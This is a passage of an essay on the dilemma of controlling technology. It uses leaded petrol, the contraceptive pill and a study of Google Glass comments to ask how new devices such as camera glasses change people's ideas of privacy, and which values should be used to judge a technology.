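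But some of the ignorance was genuine. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to understand the additive's effects. Independent researchers in 1930 would have asked better questions than Kehoe did, but they couldn't have answered all of them. Corporate power also doesn't explain why scientists took so long to learn that CFCs, which Midgley later invented, deplete ozone.

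The second horn looks strong at first, since the phase-out took decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued the first federal limit on health grounds in December 1973, as Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted it, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009). The additive's makers fought the rule in court and lost on appeal in 1976. Mielke dates the American rules for a rapid phase-down to 1 January 1986. Worldwide sales of leaded petrol ended only in July 2021, when Algeria's service stations stopped selling it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

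But Needleman and Gee report that between 1976 and 1980, with the American phase-out under way, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. General Motors had sold Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to new cars to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins converters, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed to get rid of it. This suggests that commercial interest had kept lead in petrol at least as much as engineering had.

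Even the amount of extra oil needed to remove lead was in dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated 30,000 barrels a day, whereas an industry advertisement put the figure at a million.

Engineering still mattered, because older cars ran on leaded petrol until their owners replaced them. The international campaign that began in 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded petrol, faced both kinds of obstacle. UNEP reports that the campaigners had to invest in refinery upgrades and overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers.

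## What if a technology changes the values used to judge it?

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, are interested in technologies that change what people value as well as what people do. Leaded petrol did not change the values used to judge it. Nobody in the 1925 argument over it defended poisoning people, and the regulators of the 1980s still counted poisoning as harm.

Their example is the contraceptive pill, which loosened the connection between sex and reproduction and so helped to change what many people thought about sexual morality, including homosexuality. Even if a committee deciding in 1955 whether to allow the pill had correctly forecast how people would behave, its members might not have guessed that their grandchildren would see little wrong with that behaviour. A committee meeting today would know how both behaviour and attitudes had changed, but its members would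 have grown up in a society that the pill had helped to shape, and would probably judge the pill by that society's standards.

The dilemma of control has an ethical version. Early in a technology's development, people don't know which values will eventually be used to judge it. By the time they know, the technology has changed those values and is hard to redirect.

The early half of the ethical version is arguably a special case of Collingridge's first horn, since a change in values is one more consequence that nobody foresees. In Collingridge's second horn, people can see the harm but find it slow and expensive to remove. The late half of the ethical version adds a new problem, because people may no longer think of it as harm. More information about the technology's effects would not help them decide whether their own standards or their grandparents' were better.

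### Scenarios and experiments

Philosophers had already proposed two ways of dealing with this problem, and Kudina and Verbeek find both wanting.

Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues developed technomoral scenarios, stories about how a technology and people's morals might change together. In 2009 they published one about a pill against obesity. Scenario writers start from current moral beliefs, imagine the arguments the technology would set off, and work out how people might settle them. Swierstra thinks of everyday morality as a set of routines that people hardly notice until something, such as a new technology, disrupts them.

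Kudina and Verbeek consider these scenarios too speculative to be reliable. They have a point, because each step depends on a guess in the step before. But the scenarios are meant mainly to help people notice that their values could change, and an unreliable scenario can still do that. The objection matters more if a government uses a scenario to decide whether to permit a technology.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, suggested treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. The people in charge would have to meet conditions like those for medical research, such as starting small, watching for harm and being able to stop. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that can be corrected later. Kudina and Verbeek object that van de Poel's approach means giving up on anticipating the technology's effects, though Collingridge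 would have regarded that as an advantage.

The ethical version of the dilemma suggests a different objection, that the standard for judging whether an experiment has gone badly may shift during the experiment. If a town tries street cameras for five years and the residents then say they don't mind them, the trial may have shown that the cameras are harmless, or the residents may have got used to being watched.

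### Technological mediation

Kudina and Verbeek offer a third approach, based on the theory of technological mediation, which holds that using a technology shapes, but does not determine, how people perceive, act and judge. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, gives the example of ultrasound scans in pregnancy. As well as showing the fetus, a scan helps to shape what the unborn child is for its parents and what they are in relation to it. Parents who have seen a scan may face decisions that earlier parents never had to make.

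Most work on mediation had dealt with people's actions and decisions. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, extends this work to the values people bring to those decisions. If technologies affect the meaning of a value such as privacy, researchers can look for the change as it happens by listening to people trying to make sense of a new device. Kudina and Verbeek call this studying "morality in the making". It requires less guesswork than a scenario about 2040 and still gives some indication of how people's values may change.

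### Two thousand comments on Google Glass

Kudina and Verbeek tried this out on Google Glass, internet-connected glasses with a camera and a small display, which Google released to early users in 2013. In May of that year, the news site Mashable posted a satirical video about Glass on YouTube. In 2014, Kudina and Verbeek collected 2,064 of its comments and analysed 96 of them closely. They treated a meaning of privacy as a theme only if it came up at least ten times.

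Google had talked about privacy mostly as control of information. It promised to "put you back in control of your technology", but "you" meant the person wearing Google Glass. This was little use to someone sitting opposite, who had no settings to adjust and often couldn't tell whether the camera was on. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) recount in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* that people became suspicious of Glass wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms.

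Kudina and Verbeek found four other meanings of privacy in the comments. One concerned communication. Two people talking over dinner normally assume they have each other's attention and the conversation will stay between them, and a camera and screen on one person's face put both assumptions in doubt. Another was limited access to the self, or how much of themselves people let others see. Someone can lose this kind of privacy by being stared at, even if nobody stores any data.

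A third meaning concerned experience and memory. People ordinarily forget most of what they see and let one another forget, but a camera worn all day could permanently record every awkward moment. The last meaning concerned public space. Strangers in a street usually notice each other briefly and then look away, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called civil inattention, but someone walking past a Glass wearer could no longer count on it. A rule about who controls a recording doesn't fully restore any of these things, because part of the loss comes from not knowing whether a recording exists.

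Kudina and Verbeek claim that research of this kind comes "just in time". By 2014 people knew enough about Glass to react to it, but it had not yet become part of ordinary life. They call the result a modest form of anticipation and caution that their sample is exploratory.

### Did anybody's values change?

The caution is needed because the close analysis covered fewer than one in twenty of the comments, and a theme could rest on ten remarks. The video was also a satire, so it had probably picked out the most irritating things a wearer might do. Mediation is supposed to happen when people use a technology, but very few of the commenters can have used Glass or met anyone who had.

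The main difficulty is that the study has no baseline, and a larger sample would not fix that. To show that Glass changed the meaning of privacy, we would need to know what similar people thought privacy meant before Glass, for example in 2011. All four meanings look older than Glass. Warren and Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs" in their 1890 article on the right to privacy. Goffman described civil inattention in 1963, and in 1980 the legal scholar Ruth Gavison defined privacy as limited access to a person. The commenters may have been drawing on ideas they already had, which Google had left out when it talked about control.

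Kudina later allows for this in the 2023 book, which says that technologies can reveal and reaffirm existing meanings of a value, shift the emphasis between them, or make new meanings possible. That is a more plausible account of the comments, but it is much easier to satisfy, because almost any public argument about a new device will either reaffirm an old meaning or suggest a new one.

Van de Poel and Kudina offer a better way to sort the possibilities. Their theory, which comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, treats values as tools that people carry over from earlier situations and try out on new ones. A new technology can make people feel that something is wrong before they can say what it is. They then try to work out what is at stake, with one of three results.

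In value *dynamism*, people reinterpret a value for a particular case without changing the general value. In the paper's example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread, and Jane decides that a just division gives her three because she is much hungrier. If many people reached similar conclusions in many situations, a society might come to understand justice as meeting needs rather than giving equal shares, which would be value *adaptation*. In value *emergence*, a general value appears that is not an adaptation of an older one, and the paper gives sustainability as an example.

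They classify Google Glass as mainly dynamism. It would count as adaptation only to the extent that the new meanings spread to the wider understanding of privacy. The distinction matters for the ethical version of the dilemma, which requires general values to change between the early judgement and the late one. If people only worked out how privacy applied to one device, later judges would still be using the same value. The pill is a much better example of the dilemma, but it changed values only after decades of very wide use.

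The categories are also hard to apply. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some old information about themselves removed from search results, as adaptation. They report a reviewer's objection that the value was already established, since a British law of 1974 allows people to leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. They accept that the change could also be called dynamism, or even emergence. If experts can't agree on the category after a change has happened, a researcher reading comments about a device that has been on sale for a year has little chance of telling which kind of change is under way.

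### The return of camera glasses

Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015. Other companies kept trying to sell smart glasses, mostly without success, until products such as Meta's Ray-Ban glasses moved beyond a niche (Klosowski, 2026, *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans*). Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*). Now that many more people own smart glasses, we can roughly check what became of the worries of 2013.

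Objections to Google Glass have returned almost unchanged with newer camera glasses. In August 2026 the UK Cinema Association said that many cinemas were restricting them because of piracy and customers' privacy. Constantin's *Meta smart glasses* (2026) notes that the association's 2014 rule for Google Glass asked customers not to bring such devices into auditoriums even when no film was playing. Its chief executive, who still holds the post, said then that it was hard to tell when the glasses were recording. Constantin finds the same difficulty behind recent restrictions by American school districts, a federal immigration agency and a British pub chain, which otherwise had little in common. The Express Tribune's *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) reports that courts in England and Wales have also banned the glasses.

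There is little sign so far that the spread of camera glasses has made people stop minding them. If anything, an older norm seems to be restraining their use, at least for now. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reports that online criticism is affecting whether owners wear their glasses at all.

It is harder to say whether the norm has become stricter. *Smart glasses are destroying your right to privacy*, a campaign page by Stop Smart Glasses, cites a YouGov poll from March 2026 in which 49 per cent of Britons supported banning the glasses in public spaces. That support might reflect a growing belief that people are entitled to privacy in the street, which would fit the fourth meaning in the Glass study and perhaps count as adaptation. But without a similar poll from 2013, it could equally reflect an old belief about a product that people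 now encounter. Sales figures don't settle the question either, because buyers and objectors may be different people with different values.

One of the most alarming uses of smart glasses does concern control of information. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with a face-search engine and public databases. Collins recounts that they identified strangers in public and found their workplaces, relatives and home addresses. None of the four themes from 2014 is mainly about this. The older idea of privacy as control of information fits this case well, provided the idea protects the stranger as well as the wearer.

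The campaigners' slogan is close to the ethical version of the dilemma. They want people to act "before smart glasses become the new normal", presumably because they expect people to object less once they are used to the glasses. They may be right, since wide use is still recent. But the glasses could become hard to restrict even if nobody's values change. The British government is reviewing its rules without a timetable, and EconoTimes' *UK Weighs Smart-Glasses Restrictions After MPs Raise Privacy Concerns* reports that a minister mentioned the benefits for people with visual impairments. Cinemas acknowledge that the glasses can show subtitles to customers who need them. Once people depend on the glasses in these ways, a ban would hurt them, which is ordinary entrenchment.

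### Who could have changed the device?

Verbeek suggests how Google's designers might have proceeded if they had read the comments in 2014 and taken them seriously. Designers can try to anticipate how a product will affect people's behaviour and experience, assess whether those effects are good, and deliberately build in better ones. The effects can be strong or weak, and obvious or hidden. For instance, a speed bump forces drivers to slow down, while a warning beep only encourages them to.

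This suggests some usable ideas for camera glasses. Software could force wearers to comply in courtrooms by switching the camera off. A light could show bystanders when the camera was running, which would help with the worry about communication if they noticed the light and trusted it. Automatic deletion might help with the worry about memory. A design that would restore civil inattention is harder to think of, because people may feel watched even when the camera is off. Reducing the number of glasses in use might help those people, but a company that sells the glasses is unlikely to choose that remedy.

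The study gives designers reasons to alter a device but gives the commenters no way to make them do so. Genus and Stirling's questions about who is accountable to whom apply here just as they do to a dam or a power station. Nobody could have acted on the published findings in time, since *Ethics from Within* first appeared online in August 2018, more than three years after Google had withdrawn Glass from public sale. A company or regulator could do similar research much faster. But it would still have to know when the time was right, and in 2014 nobody could tell whether Glass was about to become commonplace or disappear. Whether a study is "just in time" depends on what happens next, so the first horn of the dilemma, the difficulty of prediction, still applies.

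### Which values should do the judging?

Technology assessors usually judge a technology by a standard they consider independent of it, such as safety or privacy. Kudina and de Boer (2019), in *Can the Technological Mediation Approach Improve TA Practice?*, call this an "external yardstick". Mediation theorists doubt that such a standard exists. Verbeek argues that people can never judge technology from outside it, because technologies have helped to form the standards they would use. He concludes that ethicists should "accompany" a technology while people develop and use it, and try to improve the way people live with it, instead of acting as border guards who admit some technologies and turn others away.

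Verbeek compares opposing technology as such to being against gravity or language. The comparison holds for technology in general but not for particular products, since a cinema can ban camera glasses. He agrees that people may still reject a technology, and that some ways of living with one are better than others. He also thinks critics can keep some distance by asking where a technology's influence comes from and whether it could be different. But critics can't use these questions to decide which of two influences is better.

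Kudina co-wrote the sharpest published criticism of the technological mediation approach. *Can the technological mediation approach improve technology assessment?* (De Boer, Hoek and Kudina, 2018) distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the approach. On the weak reading, it can add to existing technology assessment, but assessors who use it this way are not really committed to the idea of mediation. On the strong reading, it offers a wholly new way of engaging with technology that is incompatible with existing assessment. The Glass study seems most useful on the weak reading. A regulator could learn from it that bystanders care about more than data, and then judge the glasses by its existing standard of privacy.

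Van de Poel and Kudina offer something closer to a test. People reinterpret a value because a situation troubles them, and the new interpretation succeeds if it resolves the trouble. They insist that success depends largely on the world outside people's heads, so people can't make an interpretation work just by believing in it. But the unease about camera glasses could end in at least two ways. People might agree on rules that protect bystanders, or they might conclude after much discussion that nobody can expect privacy in public any more. The test doesn't clearly favour the first outcome.

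Giving priority to the earlier values would not help either, because a committee today would then have to judge the contraceptive pill by the sexual morality of 1955. But later values should not automatically take priority, since a technology could then gain approval just by lasting long enough for people to get used to it.

It seems more promising to look at the reasons people give for a new value. Someone who defends the change in attitudes that followed the pill can point to women's control over their own lives, a reason that a person in 1955 could have understood and perhaps accepted. "Everyone has stopped noticing the cameras" is not that kind of reason. The distinction won't settle every case, since what people find persuasive also changes over time, but it lets someone judging after the fact approve of some changes in values without approving of all of them.
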